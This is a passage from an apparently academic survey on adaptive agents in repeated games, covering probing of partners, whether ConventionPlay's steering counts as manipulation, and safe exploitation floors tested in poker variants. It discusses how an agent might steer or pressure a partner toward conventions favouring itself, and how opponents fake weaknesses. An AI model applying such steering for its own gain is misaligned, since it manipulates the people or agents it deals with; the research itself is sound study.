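Probing can also mislead an agent about an adaptive partner. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* (2022) gives the example of an agent, Alice, whose partner, Bob, responds to the average of everything he has seen so far. If Alice spends many rounds on a poor action, Bob will keep responding to it long after she switches to a better one, so a short trial will make the better one look worthless. The paper proves that in some games, whatever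 strategy Alice uses, there is an adaptive partner with whom she earns less than the best of a few simple strategies would have earned.

Two agents that both probe can also interfere with each other. In an earlier version of *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues reported that two copies of their agent achieved 60% efficiency in the action-matching game, compared with 92% for two copies of a rival agent. A likely reason is that each copy was trying to lead.

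### Is ConventionPlay's steering manipulation?

ConventionPlay's agent has an incentive to change its partner's behaviour. It also passes the test of intent, because if the partner were going to switch anyway, the agent would do better to match it until then than to lose rounds probing. So a definition that counts all intentional influence as manipulation includes this agent. Kenton and colleagues' definition may include it too, if refusing to match a partner for a few rounds counts as pressure.

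The other definitions mostly exclude it. Both agents receive the same reward, so a successful probe benefits the partner as much as the agent. A failed probe wastes a few rounds, leaving both slightly worse off than if the agent had followed the partner immediately, but the agent doesn't aim for that loss. Telling the partner about the plan would probably make it switch sooner, whereas disclosure should make manipulation that relies on ignorance less effective. The agent also can't earn more than its Stackelberg value, which is already the best outcome in the game when the rewards are identical.

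All of this depends on the agents sharing a reward. If the convention that was best for the agent were worse for its partner, the same probing would be the seller's tactic in the trading case. Sriraman and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents with partly conflicting interests, with the aim of steering towards conventions that benefit both. However, an agent that maximised only its own reward would have no reason to limit itself to those conventions.

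### Following a partner above a guaranteed floor

The conflict between the remedies may be only partial. An agent could follow its partner as long as its own expected reward stays above a level it can guarantee by itself. Powers and Shoham proposed an early version of this idea, in which a learner should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, earn at least its guaranteed minimum against all others, and do nearly as well as possible when playing against itself.

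Most of the evidence comes from small card games. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm under which an agent risks only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes. If those mistakes have earned it 5 chips, it can risk 5 on a response that may be wrong. An opponent that makes mistakes on purpose to set a trap can therefore expect to win back no more than it gave away.

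In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent instead checks each new strategy before using it. The agent counts how often its opponent takes each kind of action, and treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only when the evidence is strong. It then computes a cautious response and the expected loss per hand if that response met the worst possible opponent. If this loss is above a set limit, the agent doesn't use the response. An opponent that fakes a weakness can make the agent choose an unprofitable response, but can't push the agent's expected loss over the limit.

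In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, this agent gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for proof of profit before changing its play. It stayed within its budget in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang audited across three games. Another agent used the same information about its opponent but mixed in the most profitable response without checking the result. Its possible loss was 13.6 times the budget. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often gave the careful agent too little evidence to act on.

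*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its agent gained 65% as much as an unrestricted best response against weak opponents and lost only 7% as much against the worst opponent. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also applies the floor to probing, so the agent can't run risky experiments to learn about its opponent.

These methods are hard to use in large games. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) note that nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for a game like no-limit Texas hold'em. They propose setting the floor at the worst result that the agent's approximate strategy could suffer, which guarantees less than an exact equilibrium would.

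Card games also test only whether an agent can resist exploitation, because a zero-sum game has no joint gains to lose. ConventionPlay's experiments test the other side of the trade-off, whether the agent can achieve joint gains, because partners with the same reward have no motive to exploit it. Piche and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing both, because their language models met cooperative and greedy partners in games where the players' interests only partly aligned.

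When interests are mixed, the guaranteed level may also be too low to help. In the trading case, the buyer can guarantee itself 5 per sale by bidding 115, and it earns exactly 5 after the seller has taught it to bid more, so a floor of 5 would never lead it to resist.

A developer could set a higher floor, but then the agent may lose a deal worth having. Suppose each of the two concert-goers gets 3 if they go together to the concert they prefer, 2 if they go together to the other one, and 1 if they go alone. An agent with a floor of 1 will follow a stubborn partner and earn 2 every time. An agent that insists on taking turns earns an average of 2.5 if the partner agrees, but only 1 if it doesn't. Insisting is better only if the partner agrees more than two-thirds of the time.

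Arunachaleswaran and colleagues offer some theoretical guidance on which outcomes an agent can safely allow. They suggest starting with the outcomes that an opponent can reach against a learner with low swap regret, then adding others that might help the learner. They proved for a broad class of no-regret learners that if these additions leave the learner's worst outcomes unchanged, no other algorithm is better overall. The learner can therefore allow some beneficial kinds of influence without worsening its worst case.

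*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) presents an algorithm that adapts to several classes of opponent but switches to enforcing a fair outcome when it finds evidence of exploitation. This is meant to remove the opponent's incentive to use an exploitative algorithm. In the concert example, it could work if the partner's developer knew about the rule in advance, since a partner that always insisted on its favourite would then earn 1 instead of 2.5. If the developer had already frozen the partner, it would keep insisting and both would go alone.
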